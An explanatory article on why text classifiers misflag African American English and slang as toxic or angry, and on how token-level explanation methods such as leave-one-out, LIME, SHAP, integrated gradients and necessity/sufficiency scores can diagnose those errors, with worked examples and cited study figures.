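# Using token-level explanations to diagnose classifier failures on dialectal and slang text

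## How text classifiers fail on dialect and slang

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to text, such as "toxic" to a comment or "angry" to a tweet. Websites use classifiers to moderate discussions, and social scientists use them to measure the mood of millions of posts. Classifiers make more mistakes on some varieties of English than on others. The best-documented case is African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many African Americans and some other people speak. Classifiers often label harmless AAE posts as toxic, abusive or angry. One way to find out why is to use a token-level explanation, which scores how much each word, or piece of a word, contributed to a single prediction.

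### From tokens to a label

A classifier splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words depending on the system. It converts the tokens into numbers and uses them to compute a score for each label, usually between 0 and 1. Someone picks the threshold a score must reach for the label to apply. If the threshold for toxicity is 0.7, a post that scores 0.72 is labeled toxic and one that scores 0.68 is not.

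Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, supplies scores of this kind. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They found that researchers turned its scores into yes-or-no labels using ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7, and often did not report the threshold. The choice matters a good deal for dialect because a threshold that falls between the typical scores of two varieties will flag many posts in one and few in the other. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used open toxicity model scored AAE text 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as Standard American English, the variety that schools and newspapers treat as the norm.

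A classifier's scores come from training, in which developers collect posts, ask people to label them, and adjust the program's internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The way they collect posts can lead to errors on dialect and slang. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) reports that toxic posts make up no more than about 3% of tweets, so a random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless text. Dataset builders therefore search for keywords that often occur in abuse. If a community uses some of those keywords casually, the search also collects its harmless posts, and annotators who don't know the usage may label them toxic. The classifier then learns to associate the community's other habits of speech with toxicity as well.

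### Dialect, slang and spelling

*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) defines a dialect as a variety that differs from the standard one in sentence structure, sounds and vocabulary. For example, African American English (AAE) has a "habitual *be*", as in "I be out every Friday", which means that the speaker regularly goes out on Fridays. Slang is informal vocabulary that changes quickly and that speakers of many dialects can share, such as "af" (short for "as f—") for emphasis. Social-media spelling changes only how a word looks, as in "dnt" for "don't".

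Real posts mix slang with dialect spelling and grammar. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, quote the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" Here "af" is slang, "den" respells "then" to match a pronunciation in African American English (AAE), and "finna", from "fixing to", marks the immediate future. Blodgett and O'Connor treat "finna" as grammar, part of AAE's system of auxiliary verbs, but Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, include it in a list of slang terms. An analyst has to decide whether such words count as slang before reporting that a classifier "fails on slang".

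Dialect, slang and nonstandard spelling can all be out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the text used to train the classifier. Slang that spreads after training has no examples in the data. Dialect is usually unfamiliar because it is scarce in the training data. Many classifiers build on language models first trained on huge collections of web text, and Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, found African American English (AAE) in as little as 0.007% of the documents in such collections. Spelling variation increases the number of unfamiliar forms. Blodgett and colleagues identified words at least twice as likely to appear in text associated with African American neighbourhoods as in other text. A dictionary of 627,685 entries lacked 79.1% of these words, compared with 58.2% of the words similarly typical of white neighbourhoods.

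A classifier can be wrong with high confidence on unfamiliar text. For example, *langid.py*, a popular program for identifying a text's language, classified the tweet about the dying phone as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

### What an average accuracy hides

Two error rates describe a classifier's mistakes better than accuracy does. The false positive rate is the share of texts without a property, such as toxicity, that the classifier wrongly labels as having it. The false negative rate is the share of texts with the property that the classifier misses. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 posts, of which 50 (5%) are in African American English (AAE).

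| | AAE posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic posts | 40 | 750 |
| Non-toxic posts that the classifier flags | 12 | 30 |
| Toxic posts | 10 | 200 |
| Toxic posts that the classifier misses | 1 | 17 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 4% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 8.5% |

The classifier makes 60 mistakes in all, so its accuracy is 94%, but it flags 30% of the 40 harmless AAE posts. Mistakes on so small a group barely affect accuracy. It would be 95.3% if the classifier made no mistakes on AAE posts, and 91.2% if it flagged all 40 harmless ones. The 30% is also a rough estimate, because with so few posts, chance alone could move it by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

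*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that labelled 94.21% of its test tweets correctly but had a false positive rate of 16.84% on the tweets in African American English (AAE).

### Five Twitter datasets

Early evidence that the problem ran through a whole field came from Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They took five collections of English tweets that other researchers, or in one case Davidson and other colleagues, had labelled for abuse:

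- Waseem and Hovy's, from 2016, has 16,849 tweets with the labels racism, sexism or neither.
- Waseem's, also from 2016, has 6,909 tweets that feminist and anti-racism activists labelled in a similar way.
- Davidson's, from 2017, has 24,783 tweets that contain terms from a hate-speech lexicon. Crowdworkers labelled them as hate speech, offensive or neither.
- Golbeck's, from 2017, has 20,360 tweets with the labels harassment or non-harassment.
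- Founta's, from 2018, has 91,951 tweets that crowdworkers sorted into hateful, abusive, spam and normal.

Davidson and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on each dataset. It gives every feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features in a tweet, and converts the sum into a probability. They used up to 10,000 features, each a single word or a run of two or three words. They chose a simple classifier because they expected any bias to come more from the data than from the type of classifier.

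Davidson and colleagues then took tweets from a public corpus in which a statistical model by Blodgett and colleagues had estimated how much of each tweet's language was typical of African American, white, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods. They grouped the tweets by user. Users whose tweets averaged at least 0.80 on the African American estimate, and no more than 0.10 on the Hispanic and Asian estimates combined, went into the "black-aligned" group. The same rule with the white estimate defined the "white-aligned" group. This gave 1.1 million tweets to represent AAE and 14.5 million to represent Standard American English. The team drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and recorded how often each classifier assigned each label.

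| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

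Racism was the only label that the classifiers did not apply more often to black-aligned tweets. The Waseem and Hovy classifier applied it to 0.1% of black-aligned and 0.3% of white-aligned tweets, and the Waseem classifier applied it equally often to both. In the same year, Sap and colleagues found that models were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive, a result that *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises.

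These percentages are flag rates. They can't be converted to false positive rates because nobody had labelled the 15.6 million tweets for abuse. The gap between 17.8% and 8.0% could reflect a difference in how much abuse the two groups wrote, but there is reason to doubt that this explains much of it. Founta's team estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the category. If that holds for both groups, most of the flagged tweets in each group were harmless.

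Davidson and colleagues also tested whether a few strong words accounted for the gap. The "-a" spelling of the n-word, which African Americans typically use innocuously, occurred fifteen times as often in the black-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones. So they compared only tweets that contained it, and then only tweets that contained "b\*tch". Most gaps shrank, and some reversed. For example, the classifier trained on the 2017 Davidson data labelled 57.8% of black-aligned tweets with the n-word spelling as hate speech, against 64.5% of white-aligned ones. One gap grew among tweets with "b\*tch", where the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of black-aligned and 2.7% of white-aligned tweets as hateful. These strong words explain part of the difference, and something else in the text, perhaps other strong words or innocent ones, explains the rest.

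The 2017 Davidson data gave the widest gaps in the first comparison, even though it over-represents AAE because some of the lexicon's search terms are common among AAE speakers. A classifier can thus perform badly on a dialect that is plentiful in its training data if the examples were collected mainly by searching for swear words and were labeled wrongly.

### Inferring dialect from location

All of these figures depend on the model used to classify authors as AAE writers. Blodgett and colleagues built it from 59.2 million geotagged tweets posted in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the surrounding Census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. They averaged these shares over each author's tweets and called the result a "rough proxy" for the demographics of the author and the neighbourhood.

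The model treats every token as coming from one of four "languages", one for each group, and each language is only a list of word probabilities. An algorithm goes through the corpus again and again and reassigns each token. The chance that a token goes to a given language is proportional to a product. The first factor is how common the word is in that language so far. The second is

(n + 10s) / (N + 10)

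where N is the number of other tokens in the tweet, n is how many of them currently belong to the language, and s is the corresponding group's share of the author's neighbourhood. A tweet's dialect score is the proportion of its tokens that end up in the African American language.

The 10 in the formula gives the neighbourhood the weight of ten extra tokens. Tweets in Blodgett and O'Connor's samples averaged 9.4 tokens, so location counts for about as much as the wording of a typical tweet. A short tweet with no dialect in it can score high because of where its author lives. Blodgett and O'Connor acknowledge this and hesitate to call the resulting collections "AAE" and "SAE".

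The model detects real dialect features. It associated 30 of 31 respellings that reflect AAE pronunciation with the African American language, and habitual *be* was about twelve times as frequent in the corpus of high-scoring authors as in the white-aligned one. But the model works on single words, so it can detect a construction only through the words that tend to accompany it. Any word that is common in African American neighbourhoods raises the score, whether it is dialect, slang, a local spelling or a musician's name. When Deas and colleagues applied the model to web pages, AAE speakers who checked the results found AAE features in 44.7% of the texts that scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those that scored 0.9 or above. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms and artists such as Lil Wayne.

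Tweets with coordinates are also an unrepresentative sample. In *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015) found coordinates on only 1.24% of tweets. The people who posted these tweets were more often young and more often women than people who had typed a city into their profile, and they used more non-standard local words. Some of what the model labels as dialect may therefore be young people's slang. Davidson and colleagues also raise a concern about circularity in their own method. If a swear word helps to mark an author as black-aligned and also helps to mark a tweet as abusive, part of the gap is built into the method.

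Studies that identify authors or dialect in other ways find gaps in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues ran their classifier on tweets by survey participants who had stated their own race. It flagged 12.61% of tweets by African American authors and 7.24% of those by white authors, though race is not the same as dialect, and these tweets had no toxicity labels either. Dorn and colleagues scored tweets from Los Angeles by their density of AAE features, such as habitual *be*, and had AAE speakers label the emotions in the denser ones so that they could compute error rates. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on the less dense tweets and 60% on the denser ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, missed joy four times as often in the denser tweets as in the less dense ones. The sample had only 875 tweets, and only three annotators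 spoke AAE. The team also counted an emotion as present at SpanEmo scores as low as 0.05, which inflates false positives in both groups, so the difference between 25% and 60% is more informative than either rate. These results may not hold for other dialects. Davidson and colleagues, for instance, excluded authors whose language matched that of Hispanic or Asian neighbourhoods.

Even a perfect measure of dialect would not show what causes the errors. Davidson and colleagues say they did not examine why their classifiers made particular predictions, and Hartmann and colleagues call the disparities in Perspective "measurable but not explicable" from outside. A gap between flag rates of 17.3% and 6.5% could come from a single reclaimed slur, dozens of harmless spellings like "dnt", or a verb form like "I be", and each cause would need a different repair.

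## What a token score measures

A token-level explanation gives each token a number, called a token score or attribution. Several methods produce these scores, and two methods can give the same word different scores because they measure different things.

This example uses an invented toxicity classifier and the phrase "sick ass beat", which is slang praise for a piece of music. To keep the arithmetic simple, "beat" always stays in the text, and only "sick" and "ass" are added or removed.

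| Text | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| "beat" | 0.10 |
| "sick beat" | 0.70 |
| "ass beat" | 0.60 |
| "sick ass beat" | 0.80 |

The phrase is harmless, so a score of 0.80 is a mistake. The two words together raise the score by 0.70, and an analyst wants to know how much each word contributed.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) covers 26 methods that answer such questions by removing parts of an input. Each method specifies how to remove a part, which output to measure, and how to summarize the many possible removals as one number per part. Many of these methods come from game theory, so researchers often call the parts "players", which here are "sick" and "ass".

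It is easy to overlook which of the classifier's outputs a token score explains. Most classifiers compute an unbounded raw score for each label, called a logit, and then convert it into a probability. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that explains logits by default, because the usual conversion makes each label's probability depend on the other labels. If an emotion classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, a word can raise the probability of "anger" just by lowering the logit for "joy". Token scores for logits and for probabilities are on different scales, so they aren't directly comparable. The example here uses the final score between 0 and 1.

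### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out measures how far the output falls when a single token disappears and everything else stays. If v(S) is the classifier's score for the text with only the players in S present, then

score of token i = v(all players) − v(all players except i)

Without "sick", the score drops from 0.80 to 0.60, so "sick" gets 0.20. Without "ass", it drops to 0.70, so "ass" gets 0.10. The two token scores add up to 0.30, less than half of the 0.70 rise.

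Leave-one-out misses the rest because either word alone is nearly enough to produce a high score, so when one is removed, the other keeps the score up. If each word alone had produced 0.80, both would have received zero, even though nothing else in the phrase raises the toxicity score. The method overcounts when cues work only in combination. If the score stayed at 0.10 until both words were present, each word would get the full 0.70. A post in dialect often contains several unfamiliar spellings and slang words, so a low leave-one-out score is weak evidence that a word has no effect on the classifier's output.

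Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used the method to find the words behind errors in movie-review sentiment classification. They measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label, so a negative score marks a word whose removal helps the classifier. One of the lowest scores, −0.82, was for "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive sentence. Another, −0.83, was for "skip" in a review that advised readers to skip work to see the film. Like "sick" in the example, both words usually signal a negative opinion but here signal a positive one.

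Leave-one-out is cheap. A post with 30 tokens needs 31 runs of the classifier, one for the full text and one for each removal.

### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", removes many words at once and looks for a simple formula that fits the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the standard software handles text:

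1. It makes 5,000 altered copies of the text. For each copy it picks a random number of distinct words and deletes every occurrence of them.
2. It runs the classifier on each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger for copies that keep more of the original words.
4. It fits a linear formula to the classifier's scores, so that copies with larger weights count for more.

The formula has the form

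score ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

where z₁ is 1 if the first word is present and 0 if it is absent, and so on. The fit chooses the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible, with a small penalty on large coefficients. Each coefficient is the token score of its word.

The weight of a copy that keeps a share k of the distinct words is

exp(−(1 − √k)² / (2ν²))

where ν, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls as words disappear. Its default is 0.25.

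These weights can change the scores a lot. Suppose the fit uses each of the four versions in the table once, with no penalty. With equal weights, it gives "sick" 0.40 and "ass" 0.30. With the default bandwidth, the full phrase has a weight of 1, the versions missing one word have about 0.50, and "beat" alone has about 0.0003. That last version then has almost no effect on the fit, which gives "sick" 0.20 and "ass" 0.10, the same as leave-one-out. This example is extreme because it removes at most two words, while a longer post has many versions between the full text and the shortest one. But Mardaoui and Garreau found a real example where the score for "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

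A linear formula also has no term for how two words interact. The equal-weight fit is off by 0.10 from the true score of every version, and predicts 0.90 for the full phrase. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier can be too irregular, even near a single text, for any linear formula to describe it well. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

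LIME needs only the classifier's output, so it works on a commercial service whose internals are secret. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) name LIME and SHAP as the two most widely adopted explanation methods of their kind, but note that LIME's results can vary from run to run.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 solution to the problem of dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. In text, a token's Shapley value is the change in the score when that token is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the tokens one at a time. The example has only two such orders.

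| Order of arrival | "sick" adds | "ass" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "sick", then "ass" | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| "ass", then "sick" | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The values add up to 0.70, exactly the rise from "beat" to the full phrase. The word added first gets most of the credit, and each word is added first half of the time, so cues that can replace each other share the credit instead of losing it.

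With n players, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of players that leaves out token i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the players in S arrive before i. The second is how much i adds to the value of S.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue for Shapley values by proving that, among methods that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only this one meets three conditions. The scores plus a base value must equal the output. A feature that is missing from the input must get zero. If the classifier changes so that a token adds at least as much as before, whatever other tokens are present, the token's score must not fall.

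Shapley values are still hard to use, despite the proof. In the table, deleting "sick" lowers the score by only 0.20, although the word's Shapley value is 0.40, because that value averages the word's effect across the original text and artificial variants of it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suspect that some of these variants are unlike anything in the training data and could distort the result. Leave-one-out is the better choice for an analyst who wants to know what a deletion would do, and Shapley values are better for accounting for the whole score.

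Exact Shapley values are also expensive. A post with 10 tokens has 1,024 possible versions and a post with 30 has more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed SHAP, a family of approximations. The best-known, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear formula as LIME does but uses a different weight for a version with m of the n tokens present:

(n − 1) / [ C(n, m) × m × (n − m) ]

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m tokens from n. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the formula must match the classifier exactly on both. In the example, this fixes b₀ at 0.10 and makes the two scores add up to 0.70. The one-word versions alone would give "sick" 0.60 and "ass" 0.50, a total that is 0.40 too high. The best fit subtracts 0.20 from each, giving the Shapley values of 0.40 and 0.30. For longer texts, the software fits the formula to a sample of versions, so its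 results are estimates. Other approximations sample random orders for adding the tokens or, for neural networks, pass scores backwards through the layers.

Each of these calculations needs a way to represent an absent token. Lundberg and Lee define the score of a partial text as the classifier's average output over the values the missing tokens might have taken. Software for text often uses a simpler method. shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a tutorial for a library that computes Shapley values, replaces each absent word with a mask token (a placeholder for a hidden word) and shifts the scores so that a fully masked text gets zero. Deleting the words instead would produce different texts and might change the token scores.

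### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, relies on gradients computed inside the classifier. A neural network represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. A large gradient suggests that a token is important, but an important token can also have a gradient of zero. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input caused the entire rise.

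The remedy is to start from a baseline, an input meant to carry no information, and move in a straight line to the real text, collecting gradients along the way. For one number xᵢ in the embeddings, with baseline value x′ᵢ,

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x

where F is the classifier's output. Adding up the scores of all the numbers in a token's embedding gives the token score.

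To apply this to "sick ass beat", imagine that each word can fade in gradually from 0 to 1, and that the toxicity score follows

0.10 + 0.60s + 0.50a − 0.40sa

where s and a are the strengths of "sick" and "ass". The formula reproduces all four scores in the first table. The gradient for "sick" is 0.60 − 0.40a, so as both words fade in together it falls from 0.60 to 0.20 and averages 0.40. The gradient for "ass" falls from 0.50 to 0.10 and averages 0.30. These match the Shapley values, while the gradients at the finished phrase, 0.20 and 0.10, match leave-one-out.

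Whether integrated gradients matches Shapley values depends on the formula. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline sets both to 0, and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, the smaller one, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

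Software approximates the average with a limited number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 are usually enough. The scores should add up to the output for the text minus the output for the baseline, so a developer can check the sum and use more steps if it doesn't match.

That sum also depends on the baseline. If a classifier gives the baseline a toxicity of 0.40 and "sick ass beat" 0.80, the token scores can explain only the 0.40 difference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and, for text, an all-zero embedding. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares two other candidates, the mask token and the padding token that fills unused space. At 50 tokens, the model's output was 0.08 for masks and 0.69 for padding. At 10 tokens, close to the average tweet length in Blodgett and O'Connor's samples, it was 0.48 for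 masks and 0.97 for padding, so neither was neutral.

A suitable baseline also depends on how the model was trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token because its model was trained to predict masked words and so learned to treat a mask as missing information. Models trained only to predict the next word have no such token, and zeros and padding are unlike their training inputs. Even a single classifier allows many defensible settings. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists eight versions of integrated gradients, which differ in the baseline, the number of steps and whether they explain logits or probabilities. A reader who is told only that an analyst used "integrated gradients" does not have enough information to reproduce the scores.

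### Attention weights

Many classifiers are transformers, neural networks that compute attention weights. These weights set how much information each token's representation takes from every other token at one step of the calculation. They differ from token scores, though some tools display them as explanations. The weights for a given token are never negative and add up to 1, so they cannot show that a word lowered the toxicity score. A transformer also computes many sets of them across several layers, with further processing in between. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, point out that attention weights do not directly determine the output, and cite a proof that they cannot be Shapley values. They still see useful information in the weights, and combine them with gradients to build new explanation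 methods.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Calling a word "important" can mean that the label would change without it, or that the word would produce the label almost regardless of its surroundings. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, give each word a necessity score for the first meaning and a sufficiency score for the second. In their example, "I hate women", a good hate speech classifier should treat "women" as fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not as sufficient, because most sentences about women are harmless.

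The necessity score estimates how often the classifier's label changes when random groups of words that include "women" are blanked out and a language model fills the gaps. A version with k replaced words gets a weight of 1/k, so versions with few changes count most. The sufficiency score estimates how often the hateful label survives, compared with a baseline prediction, when "women" is kept and random groups of the other words are replaced. In a text of n words, the weight for this score is 1/(n − k), so versions that keep little besides "women" count most. Each score uses about 100 altered texts per word.

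The language model that filled the gaps was trained on 130,430 harmless posts and comments. A model trained on all kinds of posts might instead complete a sentence about women with an insult, and the classifier would then react to the insult. Replacing words rather than deleting them also avoids some broken sentences, though the replacements were of mixed quality and tended to get worse as the number of gaps grew.

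In "sick ass beat", each slang word's necessity score differs from its sufficiency score. The toxicity threshold here is 0.5 and, for simplicity, words are deleted instead of replaced. Deleting "sick" leaves a score of 0.60, which is still toxic, and deleting both "sick" and "ass" leaves 0.10, which is not. If these two results are weighted 1 and 1/2, the necessity of "sick" is 1/3. Its sufficiency is 1 because "sick beat" is toxic without "ass". The word "ass" has the same two scores. An analyst who deleted only one word at a time would see no label change, even though either word is enough to get the post flagged.

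Balkır and colleagues tested whether the scores could predict errors. They used the Founta data, the 2017 Davidson data and a 2021 collection of Reddit posts by Vidgen and colleagues. On each dataset they trained two classifiers based on BERT, a widely used language model, one to detect hate speech and the other to detect a broader category of abuse. The test sentences came from HateCheck, a suite of short sentences built from templates. The team computed necessity and sufficiency for "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences, then compared these scores with how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups, such as "I love" followed by the group's name.

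| Classifier | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences about Muslims flagged | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences about women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.81 | 78% | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.82 | 78% | 0.34 | 2% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.74 | 78% | 0.21 | 2% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.41 | 22% | 0.43 | 31% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.88 | 82% | 0.71 | 36% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.88 | 96% | 0.64 | 42% |

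Classifiers with high sufficiency scores for a group's name tended to flag harmless mentions of the group. Those with low necessity scores tended to flag hostile wording whatever its target. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both terms, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims". It flagged 37% of complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower", while no other classifier flagged more than 14%. The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity, 0.96 and 0.97, and flagged none of these complaints. Balkır and colleagues also count flagged insults against individuals, but the complaints about objects are clearer evidence because an abuse classifier is supposed to flag insults against individuals.

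A single token score could miss the difference between these errors. The Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers had nearly the same average SHAP score for "Muslims", 0.39 and 0.37, yet the Founta classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims and the Davidson classifier flagged 22%. LIME did worse on the Davidson hate classifier. Its average score for "Muslims" was −0.002, which would suggest that the word hardly mattered, but that classifier also flagged 78% of the harmless sentences.

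Necessity is less closely linked to errors than sufficiency is. For "women", the Davidson hate classifier had a necessity of only 0.58 but flagged just 2% of complaints about objects. Six classifiers and two identity terms are also a small basis for a general rule, and the experiment did not cover slang or African American English (AAE). The scores also depend on what replaces the tokens. Using mask tokens instead of real words lowered the necessity of "women" in the Founta abuse classifier from 0.54 to 0.19, although the overall pattern across classifiers held.

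### From word pieces to words

Many classifiers split rare words into pieces, so they are especially likely to split dialect spellings and new slang. Suppose a classifier splits "finna" into "fin" and "na", and an explanation scores them 0.25 and −0.05. Neither piece means much to a reader, so Poché and colleagues made word-level scores the default in their library.

There are several ways to combine the pieces' scores. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up their SHAP scores, which gives "finna" 0.20 and keeps the total for the whole text unchanged. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest piece score, here 0.25, to compare methods with human highlights of whole words. The maximum discards the negative piece, so the word scores no longer necessarily add up to the total of the piece scores. It may also favour words with many pieces, since each extra piece is another chance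 of a high score.

Adding leave-one-out scores together is risky. The separate scores for "sick" and "ass" total 0.30, but removing both words lowers the output by 0.70. Similarly, when one piece of a word is removed, the remaining pieces can keep the output from falling much, so it is safer to remove the whole word at once. Shapley values have a milder version of this problem. With three or more players, treating two pieces as a single player can give a different number from adding their separate values.

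The software must also determine where words begin and end. *Explaining News Bias Detection* describes rules for repairing run-together words such as "tuesdayquoting" and trimming stray letters, so that "dmnboasted" becomes "boasted". Such rules suit news articles, but on tweets they could "correct" a dialect spelling such as "dnt" and hide the form that misled the classifier.

### The classifier's use of a word and its meaning

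A token score describes how a classifier used a word in one text. It doesn't show what the word means or whether it is offensive. In tests by Balkır and colleagues, the average SHAP score for "women" in openly hateful sentences ranged from −0.07 in one classifier to 0.89 in another, even though the word's meaning was the same throughout.

The score also depends on the surrounding words. In "These women disgust me so much", the Founta hate classifier gave "disgust" a necessity of 0.96. When "Muslims" replaced "women", the necessity of "disgust" fell to 0.20, because "Muslims" was enough for a hateful label. In the running example, "sick" has a leave-one-out score of 0.20 in "sick ass beat" and 0.60 in "sick beat", though it praises the music in both.

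A high score for "sick" is no evidence that the word is toxic, and it doesn't show how the classifier came to treat it as toxic. Finding that out requires looking at the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested partly on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

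## Which failures a token score can show, and which it cannot

LIME could expose the classifier's reliance on "Posting" because that one misleading word had a high score. Errors on dialect and slang often have more complicated causes. A classifier may assign a slang word the wrong sense, rely on an irrelevant word, give too little weight to the word that matters, or respond to grammar that corresponds to no word. Each failure should produce a different pattern of token scores.

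| Failure | Example | Expected token scores |
|---|---|---|
| Misread cue: a known word taken in the wrong sense | "sick" as praise, "ass" as an intensifier | A high score on the word, pushing towards the wrong label |
| Spurious cue: a word or mark that is no reason for the label | "Posting" as a sign of atheism | A high score on a word that a reader would ignore |
| Missed cue: slang that carries the meaning but gets little weight | "slaps" meaning "is excellent" | A score near zero on the word that matters |
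| Cue without a token: an absent word or an unusual arrangement of words | "she a nurse" | Scores on neighbouring words, often small and scattered |

### Misread cues

A misread cue is usually the easiest failure to find, because the highlight falls on the word that caused the error. An analyst can check the diagnosis by swapping in a word that has only the intended meaning. If "excellent beat" gets a low toxicity score and "sick beat" gets a high one, the classifier is probably scoring "sick" as an insult.

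In *The SlangTrack Dataset*, Aloraini, Nenadic and colleagues (2026) studied ten words that have both slang and ordinary senses, such as "salty", "germ" and "rodent". They collected 12,712 passages containing these words and trained classifiers to tell the senses apart. The balance of senses depended heavily on the source. "Salty" had a slang sense, such as "resentful", in 74% of the tweets but in only 19% of the passages from an older corpus of American English. If a classifier were trained on the older text, most of its examples of "salty" would refer to taste.

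The number of slang examples seems to matter too. A BERT-based classifier had an F1 score (which combines missed and false detections; 1 is best) of 0.91 for slang uses of "salty", which made up 731 of that word's 1,266 passages. For "cucumber", with 73 slang uses in 1,051 passages, it was 0.42. But "climber" reached 0.83 with only 137 slang uses, so some senses are easier to separate than others.

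Aloraini and colleagues also read through 100 errors by their best classifier and sorted them by apparent cause:

| Apparent cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Rare slang or unfamiliar abbreviations | 30 |
| Misleading nearby words | 23 |
| Several senses of the target word | 17 |
| Very long or very short text | 13 |
| Proper nouns | 10 |
| Ambiguous sentence | 7 |

The errors involving words with several senses or ambiguous sentences look like cases where the classifier misread a cue. In one, the writer complained about a mother who was a "germ freak", and the classifier missed the slang. The researchers inferred these causes from reading the texts and did not compute token scores, so each cause is a hypothesis that token scores could help to test.

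### Spurious cues

Several of the same errors seem to come from spurious cues. One tweet called somebody a "rodent-looking motherfucker", and the classifier labelled "rodent" as slang although the annotators had not. Aloraini and colleagues attribute this to the swear word next to it. If they are right, "motherfucker" should have a high token score, and removing it should change the label. In another error, the classifier labelled "brownie" as slang in a tweet about the "brownie smile song", which they attribute to the informal look of the title.

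Token scores could also correct an initial diagnosis. In a text containing "eat something after this workout" and "lol hoebag move", the classifier wrongly labelled "eat" as slang, and the researchers attributed the error to unfamiliar terms. But an unfamiliar word should have had little effect on the label. A high score on "lol" or "hoebag" would mean that the classifier was using that word as evidence about "eat", which would make it a spurious cue.

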